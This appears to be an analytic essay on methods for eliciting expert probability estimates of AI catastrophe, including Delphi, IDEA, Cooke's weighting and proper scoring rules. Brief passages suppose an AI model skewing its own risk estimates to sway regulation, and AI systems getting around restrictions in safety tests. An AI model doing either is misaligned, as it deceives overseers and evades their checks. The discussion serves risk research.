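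Gene Rowe and George Wright collected the evidence up to the late 1990s in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They compared Delphi with two simpler procedures: averaging people's separate answers without feedback (a "statistical group") and ordinary discussion.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
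| Ordinary discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

If ties are left out, a method no better than averaging would win at least 12 of 14 comparisons less than 1% of the time. The result against discussion is weaker evidence, since chance would produce five or more wins out of six about 11% of the time. Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences, and studies that found no difference may not have been published. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), an editor's note published with their review, adds that few studies had tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of those did not report the conditions under which participants worked.

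A later experiment found smaller differences. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) had 227 people answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, using face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi groups or prediction markets, where people trade bets on the answer. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi beat the meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. However, Graefe and Armstrong had deliberately chosen questions on which people were unlikely to have special knowledge (*Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets*, 2010), and a panel without special knowledge has little to gain from sharing reasons. AI experts may know a great deal that their colleagues don't, for instance about a company's unreleased models, though some would not be free to write it down.

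The harshest critic was Harold Sackman, a psychologist at RAND itself. In 1974 he argued that Delphi failed the normal standards for designing questionnaires, choosing samples and checking reliability. He complained that organisers had no systematic definition of an expert, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from lay people's. He also thought that the feedback manipulated the group into agreement, and that anonymity meant nobody had to answer for a careless opinion. Helmer replied that the attack was abusive and rested on misconceptions, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975.

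Sackman was right that agreement after feedback is poor evidence of accuracy. But his demand that Delphi meet the standards of a psychological test seems too strict, because it ignores what decision-makers would use instead. Delphi can have serious faults and still be better than the alternative. Dalkey, in *Delphi*, had asked readers to compare the method with the advice governments and companies ordinarily get from a mix of in-house staff and outside consultants.

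### Towards the truth or towards the majority

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most cases opinions converged markedly with each round. That could happen because people with poor answers recognise better ones, or because people in the minority give in.

In a survey on the goals of a school of education, published in 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant showed how easily feedback alone can change people's answers. They told participants that the group had rated one goal highly, when it had actually scored below average. In the next round, participants rated it well above average. The survey asked them to judge priorities, however, rather than probabilities.

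In 2005, Rowe, Wright and Andrew McColl studied individual changes of mind in Delphi-like groups and found that the majority's position influenced who changed. In 2011, Fergus Bolger and colleagues compared forecasters who exchanged reasons with forecasters who didn't. In both conditions, the majority opinion was the strongest influence on whether people changed their forecasts.

When panelists' errors are independent, those who join the majority improve their estimates on average, which could explain much of Delphi's good record on almanac questions. But when most of the panel shares an error, the correction has to come from the minority, who are under the most pressure to change their answers.

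Reasons may still improve the changes people do make. In an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, lay forecasters who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who received the group's median or no feedback, but when they did change a forecast, the new one tended to be better. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Bolger and colleagues, unless reasons help only when they are good. A one-line comment such as "progress is very fast" gives a reader little information beyond the number of people who agree.

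An experiment with AI experts could separate these influences without deceiving anyone. The experts would first answer privately. Before they answered again, some would see only the panel's numbers, some only the reasons, some both and some neither. Each expert who saw numbers could receive the true median of a different, randomly chosen part of the panel, labelled as such. By chance, some might see 4% and others 15%, and any difference between their second answers would measure how strongly the median influenced them.

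### 272 AI experts in three rounds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest Delphi study of AI risk so far. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, government and civil society. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantive pieces of research. They rated 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals.

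The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw histograms of the group's answers together with other people's comments, without names, and could revise their own answers. The November round worked the same way, and 214 experts (79%) finished all three rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

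The average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. Under pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
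| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as global democratic collapse. They are not P(doom) estimates, because a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina would count, as would human extinction. The 2022 tournament's medians for 2030 were far lower, but its threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, so the gap is weak evidence that experts had become more worried.

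The business-as-usual figures also assume that nobody introduces new safeguards, so they aren't unconditional forecasts. Readers can't combine the risks as if they were independent, because a single AI-assisted attack could fall under several of the 24 headings. That calculation would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely if each of the 18 had a 10% chance. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one would happen.

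### How far the estimates moved

The difference between the first and last rounds would be the most useful result for judging the effect of Delphi. Saeri and colleagues give no figure for it in the paper or its supplement, but their data are public, so other researchers could compare the rounds and count how many experts moved towards the majority.

The supplement includes comments from experts who changed their minds. One first considered schools minimally vulnerable to interactions among AI systems, but changed this to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others wrote. Another raised the estimated harm from racing between AI developers after accepting that several severe scenarios begin with companies cutting corners on safety. A third assigned governments and regulators more responsibility for unequal performance across groups, reasoning that only they can set binding rules.

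Other experts kept their ratings even though the majority disagreed. One who rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud thought the majority had made a category error, comparable to blaming judges for crime. Another said, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

At least some of the panel read the reasons and argued with them, as Delphi participants are supposed to. We can't tell from the comments how common this was, because Saeri and colleagues selected three to five per risk for being clear, concrete and distinct. An expert who moved to the most common answer in the histogram without commenting would not appear in this selection. Many of the published comments are also about responsibility or vulnerability rather than the probability of catastrophe.

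Even a full comparison of the rounds would leave it uncertain whether feedback changed the experts' answers, because every expert received it. Some may have changed their answers because of the news. Several comments mention Sora 2, a video generator OpenAI released at the end of September 2025, between the first two rounds.

### Names, summaries and pre-filled answers

The design deals well with several pressures on public estimates. No expert had to give a number in front of a famous colleague, and newspapers could not attribute an answer to anyone. Many of the panel are listed as authors of the paper, but readers can't tell who said what. Saeri and colleagues also set no target for agreement on the probability of catastrophe, and they reported that experts differed sharply on it. An older style of Delphi might have kept pressing outliers until they changed their estimates.

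Comments could still reveal an expert's status. One expert on the possible welfare of AI systems introduced an opinion with "Having published on the topic, here's my two cents". This gave readers a reason to take this person more seriously than the others, even without knowing their name.

The summaries of the comments may also have influenced the experts, who first saw a paragraph written by an AI system and could then open the full list. In the published example, on AI pursuing its own goals, the paragraph begins with the concerned experts' views and covers the sceptics' near the end, so anyone short of time would have seen the worried side first. The research team says it reviewed all such content, and one expert quoted the paragraph to disagree with it. Showing the two sides in random order would be an easy improvement.

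In the later rounds, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the survey form with each expert's previous answers to save effort. For each risk, the form had two sets of five percentages, 14 ratings of who was vulnerable or responsible, and 14 ratings of industries. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight risks, which comes to roughly 300 entries per round.

Pre-filled answers make it easy to change nothing. This probably weakened both the pull of the majority and the effect of good arguments. An unchanged answer could mean that the expert had read 12 comments and found them unpersuasive, or had clicked "next" without reading them. To find out which, organisers could leave the most important question blank in each round and pre-fill the rest, or ask experts to confirm an old answer by writing a sentence about the best argument against it.

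### Who chose to answer

Anonymity can't correct for who joins a panel. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 invitations to people in their database or colleagues nominated by participants, and 163 of these people completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

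Experts then selected themselves a second time, by choosing the risks they felt qualified to rate. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Letting experts choose helps keep them from rating risks they don't understand, since a specialist in privacy law may know nothing about biological weapons. But people tend to specialise in a danger because they think it matters, so the people who rated each risk may have been those most inclined to rate it highly.

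Everybody picked the three of the 24 risks that worried them most, which allows a partial check on whether specialists inflated the severity of their own risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and were also near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th for severity, so specialists in it had apparently not inflated its rating compared with other risks. The check can't detect a bias that all the specialists share.

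### Five levels of harm

The severity scale is probably the largest problem for the 10% figure. It let experts compare very different harms, but it also meant two people rating the same risk could have different catastrophes in mind.

Some experts worked out that $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that, so they considered catastrophe nearly certain. Someone thinking of a million deaths from the same scams would have put the probability close to zero. The average of the two answers isn't the probability of either event. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that went well for most people. The scale also had a gap, because severe losses ended at $10 billion and catastrophic ones began at $100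 billion. One participant asked which to choose for a loss in between.

It is also unclear how much of a harm AI has to cause for the harm to count. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* presented the results on a forum, where a reader wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not only AI. If cybercrime would cost $100 billion even without AI, an expert might count the whole sum because criminals now use AI, or only the extra losses AI causes.

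The five-level scale may also have raised the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed options lean towards giving each an equal share. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. With five levels, an equal share is 20%, close to the highest averages in the AI study. If an expert privately thought 5% and moved 40% of the way towards an equal share, the answer would be 11%, above the 10% threshold. Nobody has tested whether this happened. Researchers could test it by giving half of a new panel a scale that splits the catastrophic level in two, for instance at a billion deaths. They could then check whether the two parts add up to more than the other half of the panel gives the single level.

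The averages can also hide how many experts expected a catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the mean of 21.5%. With about 100 respondents, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Since answers can't fall below zero, a spread that wide suggests many low answers and a minority of very high ones, so the typical expert probably gave less than 21.5%. The interval is also likely too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent even though the experts had spent two rounds reading one another's.

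The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if this were a measured property of the risks. Saeri and colleagues are more careful in a footnote to the paper, where they describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

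Comparisons between the 24 risks should be more reliable than the percentages, because a bias that raises every estimate by a similar amount does not change their order. But this helps only where the differences are large. The mean severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale, so another panel could easily have ranked them differently.

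## Panels that combine private estimates, discussion and tests of skill

Delphi hides who said what, but experts who can exchange only written comments may misunderstand a question or each other for several rounds without noticing. Four other methods handle social influence differently. IDEA lets experts talk but has them answer alone, while the Sheffield framework asks them for a joint answer. The US process for earthquake hazards assigns arguing and judging to different people, and Cooke's classical model keeps experts apart and tests them.

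### IDEA: a discussion between two private answers

IDEA is short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of work for the Australian government on pests and diseases, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order.
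2. The experts see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true answer higher or lower, and checks that everyone understands the question in the same way.
3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Several parts of the procedure are meant to limit anchoring. Experts give their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess so that they don't anchor on the best guess. Organisers hold back past data until after the first estimate, and experts may consult anyone except each other before the discussion.

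Panel members don't have to reach a consensus, so an expert who appeared to agree in the meeting can still write down a different number afterwards. This removes much of the normative influence on the final answer. Informational influence remains, as intended, and so does any anchoring on the numbers in the graph.

Discussion can also catch plain mistakes. One group estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that surveyors would count on a coral reef in each two-minute tow behind a boat. All but one person expected 0.5 or fewer, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

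That group was part of a larger test, reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, in which Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups and asked them about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 58 who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. The groups' ranges, which should have contained the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after. The groups' best guesses improved much less. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about 52% of the time.

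Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used IDEA in a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics with 150 participants. Most participants became more accurate after discussion. Answers within a group were about as correlated after discussion as before, so talking did not noticeably reduce the number of independent opinions. This is encouraging about herding, but the questions would have answers within about a year, and members could bring each other news about them. Neither study included people who answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

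### What an impartial observer would believe

The Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also begins with private judgements. The experts read the same summary of the evidence, write down their own answers, and then see and discuss everyone's. But the group must then agree on a single set of probabilities, those that a rational impartial observer would hold after reading the evidence and listening to the discussion.

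Suppose Lena thinks the risk of extinction from AI by 2036 is 30%, and her colleagues think it is 10%. If the facilitator asked them to agree on the risk, somebody would have to give in. If the facilitator instead asks them to agree on what an observer who had heard both sides would say, Lena can accept 15% while still believing 30%. With this framework, the facilitator in effect asks for an all-things-considered view and labels it as one, which interviewers almost never do.

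The final answer is public, though, so a forceful or senior member can still influence it. An expert who wants the session to end can also say that the impartial observer would agree with the majority. Hanea and colleagues object to seeking consensus in general because the result is hard to verify or reproduce and such groups are prone to overconfidence and polarisation. A good facilitator can reduce these problems, and publishing the private first answers would let readers see how far the group moved.

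### Separate roles for advocates and judges

In the 1980s two large studies of earthquake risk at nuclear power stations in the eastern United States gave very different results for the same sites, partly because one study gave a ground-motion expert with an extreme view the same weight as the others. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined what had gone wrong and in 1997 recommended a process that assigns people roles.

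Proponents argue for a particular model of how earthquakes behave, and resource experts supply data without taking sides. Evaluators question both, then judge how much support each model deserves, including any they developed themselves. They produce a set of weighted models meant to cover every technically defensible view. Peer reviewers attend throughout and check that the evaluators have considered the alternatives fairly. The same person may be a proponent and an evaluator at different times, but has to make clear which role applies.

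In SSHAC, experts can openly defend the positions they are known for, while evaluators weigh the arguments so that advocacy doesn't directly set the answer. That would suit AI risk, where many prominent experts have already stated a probability publicly. The eight-week project with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants had plenty of proponents but no evaluators to weigh both cases. SSHAC's weakness is that its evaluators come from the same small field as the proponents, and nobody tests whether they judge well.

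### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts with calibration questions from their field, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers do, or soon will. The experts also answer the questions the organisers care about, and the organisers give more weight to those who did well on the calibration questions.

For each calibration question, experts usually give three values: one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The model gives two scores:

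- Statistical accuracy is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss those proportions by at least as much. If p is the expected share in each band and s the actual share over N questions, the calculation compares 2N × Σ s ln(s/p) with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
- Information is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.

Each expert's weight is the product of the two, or zero if the expert's statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. In this invented example, three experts have answered ten calibration questions and the cutoff is 0.05.

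| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% |
| Omar | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |
| Lena | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Lena gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten, when about one miss in ten was expected. Her weight is zero because of the cutoff, and would be only 0.4% without it. If Petra puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, Omar at 10% and Lena at 30%, the equal-weight average is 14%. Cooke's weights give 0.59 × 2% + 0.41 × 10%, or about 5%.

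Experts gain nothing by copying a famous colleague, because they answer separately and fame doesn't increase the weight of their answers. An unknown junior researcher's answers could get most of the weight in the final estimate. However, answering separately can't undo what experts absorbed from each other's papers and posts before the study. It also rules out the kind of conversation that corrected the starfish estimate.

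| Method | Contact during the study | What sets the final number | Social influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA | Discussion between private estimates | An average | Pull of the numbers seen in the first round |
| Sheffield | Discussion, then a joint answer | Agreement in the group | Deference, and pressure to finish |
| SSHAC | Workshops with assigned roles | The evaluators' judgement | Evaluators' loyalty to models and colleagues |
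| Cooke | None before answering | Scores on test questions | Opinions shared before the study |

An organiser could combine the methods by running IDEA and using Cooke's weights in its last step, as Hanea and colleagues did for one year of their tournament.

### Do performance weights beat a plain average?

There is good evidence that experts' reputations are a poor guide to their accuracy, which is a reason to test them. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on Cooke's model, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

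It is harder to show that weights improve the answer. Nobody yet knows the answers to the questions organisers care about, so researchers have to test the method on the calibration questions. They calculate weights from some of these and see how well the weighted panel does on the rest. In an early test of this kind, Robert Clemen found that weighted panels did better than unweighted ones in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

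Later results are stronger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of each study's calibration questions to set experts' weights. These weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 530 experts, and the weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

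The weighted panels won on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On accuracy alone they did slightly worse on new questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but they won overall because their ranges were narrower. Someone choosing between two drugs might welcome narrower ranges, but a government that mainly wants to avoid missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider, slightly more accurate ones.

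A weighted panel's central estimates were also closer to the truth than the average of the experts' medians, the usual shortcut, but most of the gain came from combining the experts' whole distributions before taking a median. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the weighted panel and 1.46 times that of an equal-weight panel that combined whole distributions. Weighting therefore accounts for a difference of only about 13% in typical error.

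In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while both methods of combining their full distributions gave about 200, which was correct. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts make enormous errors so often that a simple average of their best guesses may never stabilize, however many experts are added. This is a problem for quantities such as deaths or dollars. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one extreme answer distorts their average less.

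Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to be used for weighting their judgments. To test whether such differences are just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained all the differences, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They didn't, and the odds against the differences between the real experts arising by chance were at least a million to one.

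This answers part of the objection by showing that some experts are better than others at questions of the same kind, asked at the same time. Bolger and Rowe also doubted whether the skill extends to questions nobody can check, and Hanea and colleagues, who favour weights, share that concern. In Hanea and colleagues' own tournament, groups made up of the previous year's best forecasters did better than other groups, and Cooke's weights improved one such group slightly further, but neither difference was statistically significant. Cooke invented the weighting method and co-wrote both large comparisons, though the data are public.

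### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published an application of IDEA to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts about one of them, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. They did not ask for the overall risk. They split it into four factors:

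expected yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group per year × chance an attack succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each launch 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attacks each, an 8% success rate and $250,000 per success, the total rises to $72 million, although no factor doubles. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who is too impressed by AI and makes each factor 1.5 times too high will make the total about five times too high.

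The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into the network, running malicious code and encrypting the files. Experts estimated the probability of each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before. This meant they didn't have to judge a long chain as a whole, which might have led them to anchor on a single step.

Murray and colleagues linked the factors to AI by using test problems of increasing difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a given problem and all easier ones, but usually fails on anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete a particular step. Developers can then test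 a new model on the benchmarks and use its results to get an estimate of the risk.

### What nine experts did with the questions

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers was 50 best guesses per round, each with a range, a level of confidence and reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. The study used the IDEA protocol without any test of skill and gave each expert equal weight in the result.

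Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%.

One expert gave a figure that was a third of the stated baseline, the level of the factor without useful AI. Taken literally, this means that giving criminals a capable AI system would make them less effective. Murray and colleagues think the expert ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought it was far too high, in which case the answer contains useful information that the format had no place for. Another expert gave the same answer at all five levels of AI ability. This expert may have been tired, or may have concluded that the benchmark has nothing to do with that factor.

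An expert who respects her colleagues and whose answer is far from their average should be less sure of it and give a wider range. To check whether the nine experts did this, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with their distance from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts apparently treated disagreement as a reason for doubt, while others almost ignored it. The correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could have been wrong.

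The study also departed from the advice in the practical guide to IDEA by showing experts the baseline and other background before their first estimate. It's hard to ask how much AI adds to a risk without saying what the risk is to begin with. But experts who accepted the baseline may have anchored on it, and one expert ignored or rejected it, so it's difficult to know how it affected the estimates. Giving half the experts a different but equally defensible baseline would show how much the estimates depended on it.

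Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the figures describe AI as it was in October 2025. Splitting the risk into parts is mainly useful because it shows where experts disagree. Two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at 2% and 20% can argue at length without finding out why they differ. If their estimates for each part show that they agree on the number of attackers and differ only on whether AI can get past a company's defences, they know what to discuss and possibly what to test.

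### Language models as substitute experts

Completing one such model takes experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant danger well. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five invented cybersecurity experts, including the leader of a team that companies hire to attack their own systems.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human estimates, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also occasionally gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the instructions implied this was impossible.

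The humans and the language model started from the same stated baselines, so their agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks. One language model played all five roles, so their opinions are not independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five roles would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts. Their answers also varied less than the humans' did, which could make the result look more certain than it should.

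*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed these problems. Participants thought only people who understand both AI and the specific danger could give meaningful estimates, and that such people are rare. Superforecasters might partly replace them, but nobody knows whether they can judge, for example, how much a given AI ability helps with one technical step of an attack.

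Simulated experts are cheap, but using them is circular, because AI models are estimating the danger of AI models. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate AI, and skew them. Officials may also distrust a machine's estimate even if it is accurate. Many participants still wanted simulated experts tested, mainly because there are so few human ones. Several of the paper's authors also worked on the SaferAI study, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that approach.

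Jackson and colleagues also point out that any set of catastrophic scenarios leaves some out, so adding up the modelled ones probably gives a lower bound on the total risk. They add that losing control of an AI system is harder to model than a cyberattack because there is nothing comparable to cybersecurity's standard lists of attack steps and years of past cases.

### Which questions would reveal skill at judging AI catastrophe?

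Modelers normally check a risk model against what happened, as insurers check flood models against floods. No one can do this for extinction, so Cooke's approach looks attractive because it tests experts on questions with known answers and relies on those who do well to estimate the risk of extinction. This works only if skill on the test questions carries over to questions about extinction.

The obvious calibration questions are about AI progress, such as next year's benchmark scores or when a model will first complete some task unaided. Skill at these should carry over to judging when powerful AI will arrive, but perhaps not to judging whether it would be dangerous or whether people could stop it. The 2022 tournament's early results give some reason for this doubt, since participants' accuracy on short-run questions was not significantly correlated with their views of long-run risk.

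The choice of test questions can also determine the combined estimate. Weights based on the tournament's AI benchmarks, where the AI experts did better, would pull the estimated probability of extinction by 2100 towards their 3%. Weights based on all the settled questions, where the two groups did about equally well, would leave it between 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. A sceptic could propose questions about how often alarming predictions come true, and a worried researcher could propose questions about how often people have underestimated AI. Both sets would be relevant, but each would probably favour the side that chose it, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions before anyone answered them.

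Cooke's studies typically use about ten calibration questions. These can reveal that an expert's ranges are much too narrow, like Lena's, but not that an expert's small probabilities are ten times too large. If one expert gives each of ten independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none will happen if the first expert is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so ten questions can't show who is right. It would take about 300 such events, none of which happened, to count seriously against the 1% estimate.

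Splitting the risk into steps makes it easier to test experts' skill, because some steps resemble events that already happen. Experts could forecast how often AI systems will get around restrictions in safety tests, how long developers will take to notice, and whether companies will delay a release after a serious incident. Skill at these forecasts is plausibly related to skill at judging whether people would keep control of more capable systems. The last steps, from a loss of control to the death of everyone, have no close equivalent. For those steps, giving experts equal weight and publishing the range of their opinions is easier to defend than weighting them by their scores on another subject.

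Researchers could test whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another before relying on it. In the existing comparisons, the questions used to set the weights and those used to test them come from the same study, so they cover the same subject. In a harder test, researchers would set the weights using questions about AI benchmarks, then check whether those weights improve forecasts of AI accidents or of how governments respond. If they don't, there would be little reason to expect them to improve forecasts of extinction, which has much less in common with benchmarks.

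## Rewarding truthful answers about events that cannot be scored

Cooke's test questions help organisers decide whose estimate of extinction to trust, but they give an expert no reason to report that estimate honestly. When a question will soon be resolved, such as whether a company will release a model by June, organisers can use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating the probability she actually believes. Such a rule does not work for extinction, and most of the proposed substitutes pay experts for predicting one another's answers.

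### Why a quadratic score makes honesty pay

The best-known proper scoring rule uses the quadratic score, or Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an organiser pays Lena by this formula:

payment = $100 × [1 − (stated probability − outcome)²]

She believes the event has a 20% chance of happening. The last column of the table shows what she would expect if the event made payment impossible.

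| Lena states | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment | Expected payment if nobody can pay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $83 | $79.20 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $84 | $76.80 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $83 | $72.80 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 | $60 |

With the normal payment, Lena expects to earn the most by answering honestly. Any other answer costs her an expected $100 × (stated probability − true probability)², so misstating her probability by ten percentage points in either direction costs $1. Some other sensible-looking formulas reward dishonesty. If the payment fell with the gap between her answer and the outcome, instead of the square of that gap, she would expect $68 for an honest answer and $80 for saying zero.

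The quadratic score, however, gives people little incentive to report rare risks truthfully. Someone who believes a risk is 1% but says 0% expects to lose only one cent out of $100. accelxr observes in *Automated Oracle* that this score gives less credit for getting a 1% risk right than for being slightly more accurate about events with probabilities near 50%. Under a logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty for saying 0% is unlimited, but it applies only if the event happens.

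### What extinction does to the payment

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay Lena or credit her forecast. Only the payments for survival count, and the last column shows that the rule therefore pays her most for stating a 0% risk, whatever she believes.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) explains that researchers developed proper scoring rules for questions whose answers the organiser will eventually learn. For a question about survival to 2100, the organiser would have to wait 74 years. At 5% interest, the $1 that Lena would lose then for shading her answer by ten points is worth less than three cents today.

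Paying in advance avoids part of the problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But accepting such a bet reveals little about a person's probability, because the risk at which they break even depends on what they can earn on the money. That risk is 50% for someone who can earn nothing above inflation, but only about 6% for someone who can earn 5% a year above it.

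### Paying for a prediction of another group's answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a payment that doesn't depend on how the event turns out. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into separate teams. Each person earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best guess at their median is her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on because each expects the others to.

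Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another could settle on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they expect one another to say zero, none of them gains by doing the work. But if they know that at least one of them always works hard, and believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable choice.

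There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on ordinary questions. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 lay people to three groups and had them forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery. The first two groups had nearly identical median errors, both smaller than the lottery group's. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of answers, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

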